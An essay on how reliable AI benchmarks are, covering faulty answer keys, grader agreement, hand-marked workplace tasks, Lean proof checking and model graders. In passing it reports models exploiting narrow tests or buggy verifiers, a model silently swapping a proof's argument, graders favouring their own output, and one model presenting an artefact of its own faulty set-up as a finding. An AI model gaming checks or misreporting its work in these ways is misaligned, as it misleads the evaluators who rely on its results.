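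In 2024 OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI used the most severe rating. By this standard, 61% of the tasks had tests that might reject a valid fix, and 38% had descriptions that were too vague. OpenAI discarded 68% of the tasks and chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

Even this review missed many faulty tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, which its o3 model had failed to solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least 59% of these, or about 82 tasks, had faulty tests or descriptions. That is 16% of the whole benchmark, and there could be more among the tasks OpenAI didn't audit.

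The first reviewers understandably missed these overly narrow tests, because spotting one requires a developer to imagine a correct fix that the original programmer didn't write. Once models have attempted the task many times, an auditor can check whether any of the failed fixes should have passed.

SWE-bench Verified also shows that wrong keys can become a problem without adversarial filtering. Faulty tasks were a minority of its 500 tasks but a majority of those o3 struggled with. As models solve more of the sound tasks, faulty ones make up a larger share of the unsolved tasks. A benchmark that removes the questions strong models already answer correctly starts out with this larger share of faulty questions.

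If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the ceiling would be about 84%. The five leading models in Amin's figures were already close to that, so their similar scores probably reflected a saturated benchmark more than a stall in progress. The ceiling isn't firm, because a model can sometimes pass a faulty task by guessing what a narrow test requires or reproducing the original fix from its training data. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark partly because it found signs of such contamination. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor from Scale AI.

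Other benchmark builders have started to publish repaired versions. Artificial Analysis lists Terminal-Bench 2.1 as an update to version 2.0 that fixes the instructions and computer environments, so that agents don't lose marks for faults in the set-up. It also lists a revised version of CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, and marks the scientific coding benchmark SciCode as under review.

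### What wrong keys do to scores and rankings

Besides lowering the ceiling, wrong keys can give a less capable model extra marks if it repeats the author's mistakes.

A benchmark might have 100 items, 20 of them with wrong keys. Model A answers 90 items correctly, 72 of the 80 with sound keys and 18 of the 20 with wrong ones. It gets no credit for those 18, so it scores 72. Model B answers only 64 of the sound items correctly, but gives the same wrong answer as the key on 10 of the others. It scores 74 and ranks above A. With a correct key, A would score 90 and B at most 74.

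B might share the author's mistakes because both relied on the same flawed textbook, or because the mistakes are common. The published key might also have been in B's training data, in which case contamination would directly improve B's ranking.

Models get some credit on faulty items. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues edited, the seven models matched the original key between 8% and 20% of the time. Some of those matches were probably legitimate, since not every edit changed the answer. Before the edits, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on these questions with 20%, and GPT-5.2 ranked third with 14%. Afterwards, GPT-5.2 ranked first with 52%, and Opus 4.6 second with 50%. With only about 560 questions, that two-point lead could easily be due to chance.

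Across all the questions without images, the repairs left the models in the same order but changed the gaps between them. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9, because GPT-5.2 had lost more marks to faulty questions. When Artificial Analysis (2026) made its marking of several benchmarks more robust in August, scores rose slightly and the rankings again stayed largely the same. Wrong keys seem more likely to mislead people about how good models are than about which is best, unless the models are very close.

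Estimates of the ceiling are also less certain than they look. According to LabIndex, a website that collects information on benchmarks, Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10% of GPQA Diamond questions are invalid, which would put the ceiling at around 95%. But the top score listed by Artificial Analysis is 96.3%, or about seven misses in 198 questions. If ten questions are invalid, the model must have matched the key on at least three of them. This is unsurprising because a guess matches any key a quarter of the time, and the intended answer to an ambiguous question is often easy to spot.

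Claude Fable 5.2 has reached 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, and we can estimate, with the same caution, how much room is left. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong and models never match them, the ceiling is about 85%. If the 26% of questions that Zhai and colleagues edited are all faulty, and models match the original key on 8 to 20% of those, the ceiling is between 76% and 79%. Fable 5.2 could be ten points below the ceiling or almost at it. Higher scores on the original version might be a bad sign if models are learning its mistakes.

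### Is difficulty to blame?

For comparison, MMLU is the best-studied older and easier benchmark. Its questions came from existing exams and study materials, and were not filtered to keep only those that language models got wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) reports a human recheck of 5,700 of these questions, 100 from each subject, released as MMLU-Redux. It estimates that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. The rate varied widely between subjects, reaching 57% of the questions checked in virology.

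| Benchmark | What counted as a fault | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Any error in the question, the options or the key | 6.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Invalid question | 5–10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all subjects | Experts disagreed with the answer | 15.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagreed with the answer | 18%, or 25% if one expert was enough |
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology without images | Published research contradicted the answer | About 29% |
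| Humanity's Last Exam, all questions without images | Auditors changed the question or answer | About 26%, inferred from scores |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | Epoch AI corrected or removed the problem | Nearly 40% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Faulty tests or description | At least 16% |

These figures aren't directly comparable. A change of notation is counted as a fault in one row but not in another, and unclear questions are sometimes counted as faults and sometimes marked only "uncertain". The auditors also had different amounts of help from models, which can now find mistakes that people would have missed in 2024. The rate in a new audit of MMLU might well be higher than 6.5%.

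Humanity's Last Exam has at least twice MMLU's rate of wrong answer keys by every standard that auditors have applied to it. Its organisers rejected questions that models answered correctly, which tends to raise the share of wrong keys, and checked the remaining answers only quickly. The audits don't show how much of the difference comes from this filtering, because the questions are also harder to write and to check.

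GPQA Diamond's questions are much harder than most of MMLU's, but the estimated share of invalid questions is about the same. The set includes a question only if both expert reviewers reached the official answer themselves and most of the non-experts got it wrong. A wrong key could therefore get into the set only if two experts independently made the question writer's mistake. So a hard benchmark can have a reasonably accurate answer key if its builders can find and pay two people able to answer each question.

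Tier 4 of FrontierMath shows the risk of relying on the problem author's effort alone to get the answer key right. Solving such a problem independently could take another mathematician almost as long as the original solution took, and few benchmark builders have paid for that check.

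## How far do experts agree when an answer has no key?

GPQA could treat an answer as correct once two experts had separately reached it. That check doesn't work for a legal memo or a research plan, because two good lawyers will write different memos. Evaluators have to ask people to judge each piece of work, so the score is only as reliable as those people's judgement.

Benchmark builders turn to tasks without answer keys partly because models master tests with keys first. Developers can also use answer keys for training, by having a model attempt huge numbers of problems and reinforcing whatever led to correct answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links recent gains in coding and mathematics to this method, called reinforcement learning, which is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Epoch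 AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up as much. Measuring progress on those tasks requires someone to grade them.

### Agreement and luck

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. This share can be high even when the graders are nearly useless. If two people each pass 90 out of 100 essays at random, they will agree on about 82, because both will pass about 81 and both will fail about one.

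Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), so it equals 0 when graders agree only as often as luck would produce and 1 when they always agree. Here are two pairs of graders who each disagree on 16 essays out of 100:

| | Both pass | Both fail | Disagree | Agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
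| Each grader passes 90 | 82 | 2 | 16 | 84% | 82% | 0.11 |
| Each grader passes 50 | 42 | 42 | 16 | 84% | 50% | 0.68 |

The graders in the top row agree on hardly any of the failing essays, which matter most for finding out what a model still gets wrong.

Chance agreement also changes as models improve. When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, a panel of 40 judges accepted 2.5% of the best agent's freelance work (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). Two judges who each rejected 97.5% of the work at random would agree 95% of the time. At Claude Fable 5.2's more recent score of 41.3%, chance agreement is about 52%. High agreement among the judges in 2025 would therefore have been weak evidence that they could grade today's models well.

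### Professionals comparing documents

Patwardhan and colleagues found that two GDPval graders agreed about 71% of the time in blind comparisons of models' office work with professionals'. If the two sides win about equally often, chance agreement is roughly 50%, so kappa would be around 0.4. The graders spent about an hour on each comparison, so carelessness is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

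Two different situations could produce 71% agreement. In the first, one document in every pair really is better, and each grader independently picks it with probability *p*. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.71, which makes *p* about 82%. The graders are fairly good but make mistakes, and a majority vote of three would pick the better document about 92% of the time.

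Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, and that the whole profession prefers the same document in 42% of the pairs and is evenly split on the other 58%, perhaps because half of all accountants like a short summary and half want every assumption spelled out. Two graders then agree on all of the 42% and half of the 58%, which again comes to 71%. Adding graders will measure the split more precisely, but it won't reveal which document is better in the split cases, because there is no fact about which one is better.

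Agreement between pairs of graders can't show whether they disagree because of independent mistakes or different tastes, but using ten graders per comparison could. If they are making independent mistakes, the votes should cluster around eight to two. If they have different tastes, some votes will be ten to zero and others close to five to five. Evaluators could also show graders the same pair of documents again a few weeks later. A grader who made a mistake may well choose differently, while one with a settled preference will probably choose the same document.

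Even this wouldn't separate taste from ignorance, since a grader who doesn't know that a tax rule has changed will make the same mistake twice. To find those cases, the graders have to explain their choices to each other. If one says "I missed that", the disagreement came from an error. If each understands the other's reasons and they still disagree, the question probably has no single right answer.

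The distinction affects how to interpret a high score. A model that wins half its comparisons with professionals might produce work as good as theirs, or it might produce work that half the profession likes and the other half would send back. Work of the second kind would suit only buyers who agree with the half that likes it.

### Physicians writing rubrics

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes it as 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The model being tested writes the next reply in each conversation. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, and each criterion adds or subtracts points. A model grader usually applies these rubrics, so the physicians influence the scores mainly by writing them.

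A rubric divides one judgement into smaller ones. Two physicians may disagree about whether a reply to a worried parent is good, but they can usually agree on whether it includes a question about how long the child has had a fever. The rubric makes marking more consistent, though it may not settle what a good reply is.

For example, a reply might give clear advice on fluids and medicine but not ask how long the fever has lasted. One physician's rubric awards eight points for clear advice and two for the question, so the reply scores 80%. Another physician's rubric awards four and six, so the same reply scores 40%. The physicians agree on what the reply contains but disagree on how to weight it, and a measure of agreement between markers won't detect that disagreement.

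OpenAI also produced a smaller version of HealthBench that uses only criteria several physicians agreed were important for the conversation. This makes the score easier to defend, but it leaves out cases where physicians disagree about what matters, which may be where a patient most needs good judgement.

The survey's main finding about HealthBench is that average scores can hide dangerous weaknesses. The leading models' average scores doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower than their average, and they remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. Even an expert grader who sees only one reply per conversation can't tell whether another attempt would leave out the warning to call an ambulance.

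### Marking a proof

Mathematicians probably agree more than accountants or doctors, because a proof is either valid or not. But the published results are mostly final verdicts, so it is hard to tell how often the markers disagreed before reaching them.

OpenAI had three former medallists independently mark each proof its model wrote for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and it settled a score only when all three agreed. The two experts who marked each exam in *ScienceArena* also settled their scores together. Discussion can help get the mark right, since one marker may have noticed a gap that another missed. But requiring consensus makes the final agreement 100%, so we'd need the marks from before the discussion to learn how reliable a single marker is.

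Research-level proofs are harder to mark because there may be no official solution or agreed marking scheme. In early 2026, Google DeepMind entered its research agent Aletheia for the first batch of First Proof research problems. By majority verdict, the experts who assessed its work judged six of the ten problems solved, but they were unanimous on only five of those and split on the other. A careful report would therefore give the score as "five or six" out of ten, a difference of ten percentage points.

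Two experts can disagree about a proof without either making a mistake in logic. Mathematicians leave out steps they expect the reader to fill in. If a mathematician writes that a bound "follows by a standard argument", a specialist who has used the argument many times may accept it, while someone from a neighbouring field may call it a gap. They might agree on what is missing and how to supply it, but disagree about how much a proof has to contain. A marking scheme can settle that in advance by specifying which steps need a justification.

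### Would Epoch AI use the work?

Epoch AI avoids some of these problems by asking the narrower question of whether its own staff would accept a model's work. The idea began in February 2026, when Anson Ho, a researcher there, gave models tasks from Ho's own job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an article by Claude Opus 4.5 that looked all right at first but had so many problems of style and accuracy that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch. Ho put the chance that a model would produce a publishable article on the first try by the end of 2026 at 5%, even allowing for two rounds of staff comments.

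Epoch expanded this into its Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October edition, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

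In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used rubrics that listed what Epoch would expect of an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average.

One of Astra's failures shows why such work needs an expert reader. Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models, and it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Such a write-up can look competent, and a grader has to know how these experiments work to suspect the set-up.

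*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) gives results for six recent models, again marked by hand. None met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

The gap suggests that hand-marked work can separate models that other tests can't, but 11 tasks are too few to be conclusive. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error would be about 7.5 points, and a 17-point lead would be 2.3 standard errors. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the lead would be 1.9 standard errors. The kind of work also matters. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, OpenAI put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable, according to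 IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

A model can average 82% without passing any task because meeting all of a rubric's criteria is much harder than meeting most of them. If a task has ten criteria and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten in 14% of attempts. At 65%, it will do so in about 1%. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean that automation is 65% complete, partly because models may be meeting the easier criteria. On the main measure of Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal work that IBTimes UK also describes, a submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero.

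The models also failed every task partly because Epoch leaves out work that models can already do. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Adding one task at 100% to eleven that average 65% would raise the average only to 68%, but the number of tasks passed would go from zero to one.

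Epoch's staff are the right people to decide whether Epoch would publish something, so their verdict can be authoritative even if other editors would disagree. But the result is mostly about Epoch. Standards differ even within one organisation. In the November test, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor at analysing a data centre, but not the level it expects of an employee. The graders also have a personal interest in the result, because they are judging whether a model could do their jobs.

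### Work that METR finds hard to score

METR, which measures time horizons, faces the same difficulty. Its report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation. The report also covers work that is harder to score and more relevant to whether AI could take over AI research.

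In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. But it also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

These two findings can both be true if the bar is lower than usefulness. A design can be competent without being one that METR would spend money on, for instance because it duplicates an existing test. Counting useful designs gives zero in both years, so a yes-or-no verdict misses the improvement that the graded judgement shows, from "clearly below" the bar to "borderline above" it. However, that improvement is real only if the researchers kept their bar in the same place for a year.

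Another task asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Evaluators can only assess the models here by comparing their marks with human ones, but even good judges will often disagree. Suppose each philosopher picks the stronger of two arguments 85% of the time, with independent errors. Two philosophers will then agree on about 75% of pairs, while a flawless judge would agree with either of them on 85%. A model that agrees with a philosopher more often than other philosophers do may therefore be a better judge than they are. It may also just have learned what is fashionable in the profession, and evaluators can't tell which from the marks alone.

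Matt Putz, who worked on the METR report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has found that its models do less well on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about what this gap means, and it is hard to interpret partly because the two kinds of work are marked by different standards.

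### How grading errors hide progress

Even when every answer really is good or bad, graders' mistakes make models look more alike than they are. Suppose graders pass 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. A model whose answers are good 95% of the time will score 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 20% = 86.5%. A weaker model, whose answers are good 85% of the time, will score 79.5%. The measured gap is therefore 7 points, although the real gap is 10.

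In general, grading errors multiply the gap by the pass rate for good answers minus the pass rate for bad ones, here 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A perfect model would score only 90%, so grading errors lower the maximum score, as wrong answer keys do. A model that never gave a good answer would still score 20%.

The errors reduce statistical significance by more than they shrink the gap, because scores further from 100% also vary more by chance. With 100 tasks and the unpaired formula from earlier, the measured gap would be 2.4 standard errors with perfect graders but is only 1.3 with these graders. An evaluator using them would need about 330 tasks to reach 2.4. A benchmark can therefore seem to have stopped separating the best models when the models still differ but grading errors obscure the difference.

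If evaluators know the two pass rates, they can undo the shrinkage on average. They subtract 20 points from the score and divide by 0.7, which turns 86.5% back into 95%. They can estimate the rates by mixing in work of known quality, such as a sound proof and a copy with one subtly wrong step. The correction restores the size of the gap but doesn't make it more certain, because it increases the noise by the same factor.

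This also assumes that graders are equally good at spotting every model's mistakes, which may not be true. Suppose they pass 70% of the weaker model's bad answers, because its fluent writing hides the gaps, and still pass only 20% of the stronger model's. The weaker model's score rises to 87%, and it overtakes the stronger one. Persuasive errors can therefore reverse a ranking, which shrinkage alone can't do. As models get better at producing work that looks right, this is the more serious problem, and applying the same correction to both models would make it worse by widening the false lead.

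### What better grading can fix

Blinding stops graders from favouring a person or company by name. This helps in comparisons like GDPval's, where a professional may not want a machine to win. But people who read many AI responses learn to recognise their style, and hiding the author doesn't stop graders from preferring long or confident documents.

More graders help if their mistakes are independent. With the pass rates above, a majority of three would pass 97% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, and the measured gap would grow from 7 points to 8.7. The cost would triple. But if all three graders skip the same appendix or lack the same knowledge, the second and third add almost nothing. For a fixed number of hours, it is often better to grade more tasks once than fewer tasks three times, but the evaluator still needs more than one person to grade some of the tasks to find out how often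 graders disagree.

A grader's standard can also drift. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight entries at a research competition on AI incidents, reading seven of them in one long evening. A script later showed that Schipper's standard had dropped by three quarters of a level. This is one person's experience with eight reports, but if a grader marks all of one model's work before starting on the next model's, a falling standard will make the second model look better. Putting the work in random order turns the drift into noise that affects both models equally.

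Graders can't mark work in random order when the models come out months apart. GPT-6 Astra scored 65% in Epoch's October report and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% in November, which could mean that the newer model is no better at this work, or that it is better and the marking became stricter. Evaluators can check by mixing some of the October work, unlabelled, into the November batch. If it gets lower marks than it did in October, the marking has become stricter.

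Rubrics help graders apply a standard more consistently, because they can return to a written list, but they work best for faults that somebody expected. A rubric for Astra's pilot experiment might include a mark for stating the main finding clearly. Astra's write-up did so, and a grader who followed the rubric exactly would award the mark, even though the finding was an artefact of the experiment's settings. An evaluator who revises the rubric partway through, as olympiad judges do, needs the experts again to re-mark the earlier models' work.

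## Can software and AI models do the checking instead?

Human graders are slow and expensive, and they don't always agree, so evaluators automate as much of the checking as they can. A program can check a proof line by line, an AI model can grade responses, and rival models can look for mistakes in each other's answers. People still have to check something in each case, and the difficulty of that work determines how many experts a benchmark needs.

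### From the Kepler conjecture to Lean

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pile of oranges. Twelve referees for *Annals of Mathematics* reviewed the proof for four years and were "99% sure" that it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales then began a project to have a computer check the proof, which ran from January 2003 to August 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the project took about 20 work-years and that the result was about 500,000 lines long.

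Lean is now the most popular language for formal proofs like this, and OpenAI also used it for its Yang–Mills proof. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, someone might write the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n*, and their sum as 2(*m* + *n*). A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from a definition, a rule of logic or a theorem that Lean has already checked. If the last expression were 2(*m* + *n* + 1), the kernel would reject the proof. The rest of Lean is much larger and lets people write proofs in a convenient shorthand, but those proofs must still pass the kernel's check.

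AI models can now write most of a formal proof. On 4 September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its system wrote in 11 days. Line counts exaggerate the speed-up because AI models write long-winded proofs. When the company Math Inc. formalised a result about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, pruning cut the code from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. Even so, AI models have largely removed the bottleneck that held up the Kepler project for a decade.

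### Someone has to read the statement

As the Yang–Mills proof showed, the kernel can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, illustrates this with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem. This version states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

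People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak, like the earlier one about even numbers below a trillion, is more dangerous because a model can prove it.

A mathematician who knows Lean can catch such mistakes when the statement is short, but some statements depend on long chains of definitions. Stating one version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

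Buzzard considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that this statement is right. The theorem claims its list is complete, so if a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the statement would be false and Axiom's system couldn't have proved it. This reasoning only works for statements that small errors tend to make false.

Even a correct Lean statement may not be the one a reader expects. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026. Buzzard estimates that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper.

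The written proof can also differ from the formal one, as in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that a model asked to translate a written proof can replace a faulty argument with a sound one without flagging the change, because it succeeds as soon as Lean accepts any proof of the theorem. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, though this worst-case result doesn't show how often translation fails in practice. Lean code is enough when a benchmark only requires a proof of the theorem, but someone still has to read the written reasoning if that is being graded.

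### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was easier for humans to check than one might expect because its statement is so short. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

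The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Its Mathlib statement is one line: if the function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is ½. A reader has to know that 1 is excluded because the zeta function has no value there, and Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one because functions in Lean need a value everywhere. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported this formal statement before anyone had proved the hypothesis, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's proof.

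The Lean and Mathlib communities then had to check that the 17 million lines proved that exact statement, because a library that size could contain a line giving the name "RiemannHypothesis" to something much easier. They put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Dozens of people also compiled the code, got the same exported proof, and ran it through several proof checkers.

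Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another took just over three minutes on 64. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude had also helped find the proof, but this matters little because the checkers are ordinary programs, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the proof and run them again.

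The checkers can have bugs, though, and AI models may find them. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof only because of a bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the disproof also passed a week-old version of the main independent checker, which had an unrelated bug. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and colleagues released a fix an hour after someone reported the problem.

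A third checker had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had copied the design of that part. Several checkers therefore give less protection if their designs share a source, just as extra human graders help less if they share a blind spot. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities also used two checkers with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem.

Nobody has an explanation yet. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. The mathematician Daniel Litt considers the proof very likely correct but says no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. A benchmark can score a proof as correct without that understanding. If the statement fits on one line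 and the checkers are good, a handful of experts can certify a result that nobody could referee in the traditional way.

### Unsolved problems that a program can mark

A benchmark builder can avoid formal proofs by asking for a mathematical object, such as a set of numbers, instead of an argument. In 2019 Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found three whole numbers whose cubes add up to 42, after a search that used more than a million hours of computing time. Each number has 17 digits, and a computer can check the sum in an instant.

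Epoch AI's set of open problems works in the same way. It says some of its checking programs, called verifiers, do little more than test whether integers satisfy an equation, while others need specialised mathematics. Epoch chose this format because research papers are laborious to mark and even human experts make mistakes. It adds in *FrontierMath* that AI models can't yet reliably mark advanced proofs.

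Most of the human work comes before any model attempts the problem. According to the call for problems on 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education website, contributors should supply an account of the problem's history and significance, an exact prompt, and a verifier with documentation and test cases. Pay depends mainly on how complex the verifier is. Payments to mathematicians are the project's main cost, according to Epoch AI's *open problems*. Epoch sells access to the verifiers to help cover this cost, and OpenAI was the only buyer when Epoch wrote the page.

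Access to a verifier can't leak the answer, because nobody knows it. But a developer can use one to find out which of thousands of attempts succeeded, or to train a model on the problem. A bug in the verifier would also be riskier than usual, because a model that makes enough attempts may find an object that passes the test without solving the problem. A mathematician therefore still needs to look at the first apparent solution.

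The format also limits what counts as success. Suppose a problem asks for a curve with a certain property, and a model proves that no such curve exists. The proof could be excellent mathematics, but the verifier would have no curve to test, so the model would get no credit. Epoch would need a formal version of the proof or a human referee to mark it.

### Models that mark other models

Most work that people want from AI has neither a formal statement nor an output that a program can test, so evaluators increasingly use AI models as graders. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that using the proof checker Lean to check Claude is less circular than it sounds, because Lean follows fixed rules while an AI model is statistical. A model grader is statistical too. Its verdict is an informed guess, especially when it has no answer key or rubric,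 so someone has to measure how often it is right.

Patwardhan and colleagues used an experimental model grader for GDPval. It agreed with human experts on about 66% of comparisons, while two experts agreed with each other on 71%. If all the disagreement comes from independent mistakes, the model grader picks the better document about 75% of the time, compared with 82% for a single expert. The grader is useful for quick tests during development, but a panel of experts would be a much better judge of a close contest between two leading models.

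A single agreement figure can also hide favouritism. Suppose experts compare 100 pairs of documents from models A and B, and prefer A's in half of them. One grader reverses five verdicts in each direction, so it agrees with the experts 90% of the time and A still wins 50 comparisons. A second grader reverses ten verdicts, all in A's favour. It also agrees 90% of the time, but A wins 60. If the second grader is model A itself, its preference for its own output has given it a 20-point lead over B, although the experts had the two models tied.

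To detect whether a model grader favours its own work, evaluators have to compare its errors on that work with its errors on other work, using pairs that people have already judged. The same method works for other biases. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that model graders favour longer responses and are swayed by the order in which they see them. Order is the easiest to deal with, because an evaluator can show each pair in both orders and discard the verdicts that change. Length is harder to correct for, since the longer response is sometimes better. Hiding the models' names may not remove a grader's preference for its own style, so it is safer not to let a model grade its own work or that of closely related models.

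### When nobody can check the grader

These checks all need people who can tell which verdicts are right. As the work gets harder, an AI grader may have to grade responses from a more capable model, on questions that people can't judge either.

Suppose a model without an answer key grades responses to 100 questions by comparing them with its own answers, 80 of which are right. A copy of the grader would give the same answers and score 100. A better model with 95 right answers could match the grader on at most 80 correct answers and 5 shared mistakes, so it would score 85 or less and rank below the copy.

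When checking is easier than solving, an AI grader can judge answers it couldn't have produced. For example, it may be able to follow a proof it couldn't have found. When it can't follow the reasoning, it has to judge by whether the response looks plausible, and a correct but surprising answer may look less plausible than a familiar mistake.

Validation can miss an automated grader's errors, because people can only validate it on responses they can judge themselves. Suppose they can judge 600 of 1,000 responses, and the grader agrees with them on 95% of those. If it is right on only 60% of the other 400, its overall accuracy is 81%. Those 400 are also likely to include most of the responses on which the leading models differ.

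Evaluators can partly get around this by using questions whose answers they know by construction. For example, someone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the product, even if they couldn't have found them from the product alone. Evaluators can then test the grader on problems that are too hard for it to solve. But such questions are unusual, and a grader that handles them well may still misjudge a research plan.

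### Looking for one mistake

Marro and colleagues propose a way to compare models when people can't mark their answers. They are concerned with what they call the post-comprehension regime, in which at least one of four conditions holds:

- People can't reliably write questions that are hard enough for the best models.
- People can't verify a reference answer, even if a model supplies one.
- People can't judge a complete response.
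- People can't tell whether a question is really difficult or just badly posed.

Marro and colleagues suggest that people may still be able to confirm a specific mistake. Suppose a 50-page proof relies on the claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n*. Checking the whole proof might take weeks. But if a critic points out that *n* = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, anyone can see that the claim is false. They call this kind of evidence a witness, and it lets a judge confirm an error from a short excerpt without understanding the rest.

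They count an answer as correct if no critic produces a witness that a judge upholds within a fixed budget of effort. The method turns this into a game between two models, a questioner and an answerer:

1. The questioner writes a question and its own answer.
2. The answerer looks for faults in both. If the judges uphold one, the question is dropped.
3. The answerer writes its own answer. If it fails to produce one, the questioner wins.
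4. The questioner either accepts the answer, in which case the answerer wins, or points to a specific fault.
5. The two models debate the alleged fault for up to five turns each, and the other models in the study vote on it. If the vote isn't unanimous, a person decides.

The second step requires questioners to be able to answer their own questions, so a questioner can't win by asking impossible ones. The questioner can also object that an answer is too incomplete to check, and if the judges agree, the answerer loses.

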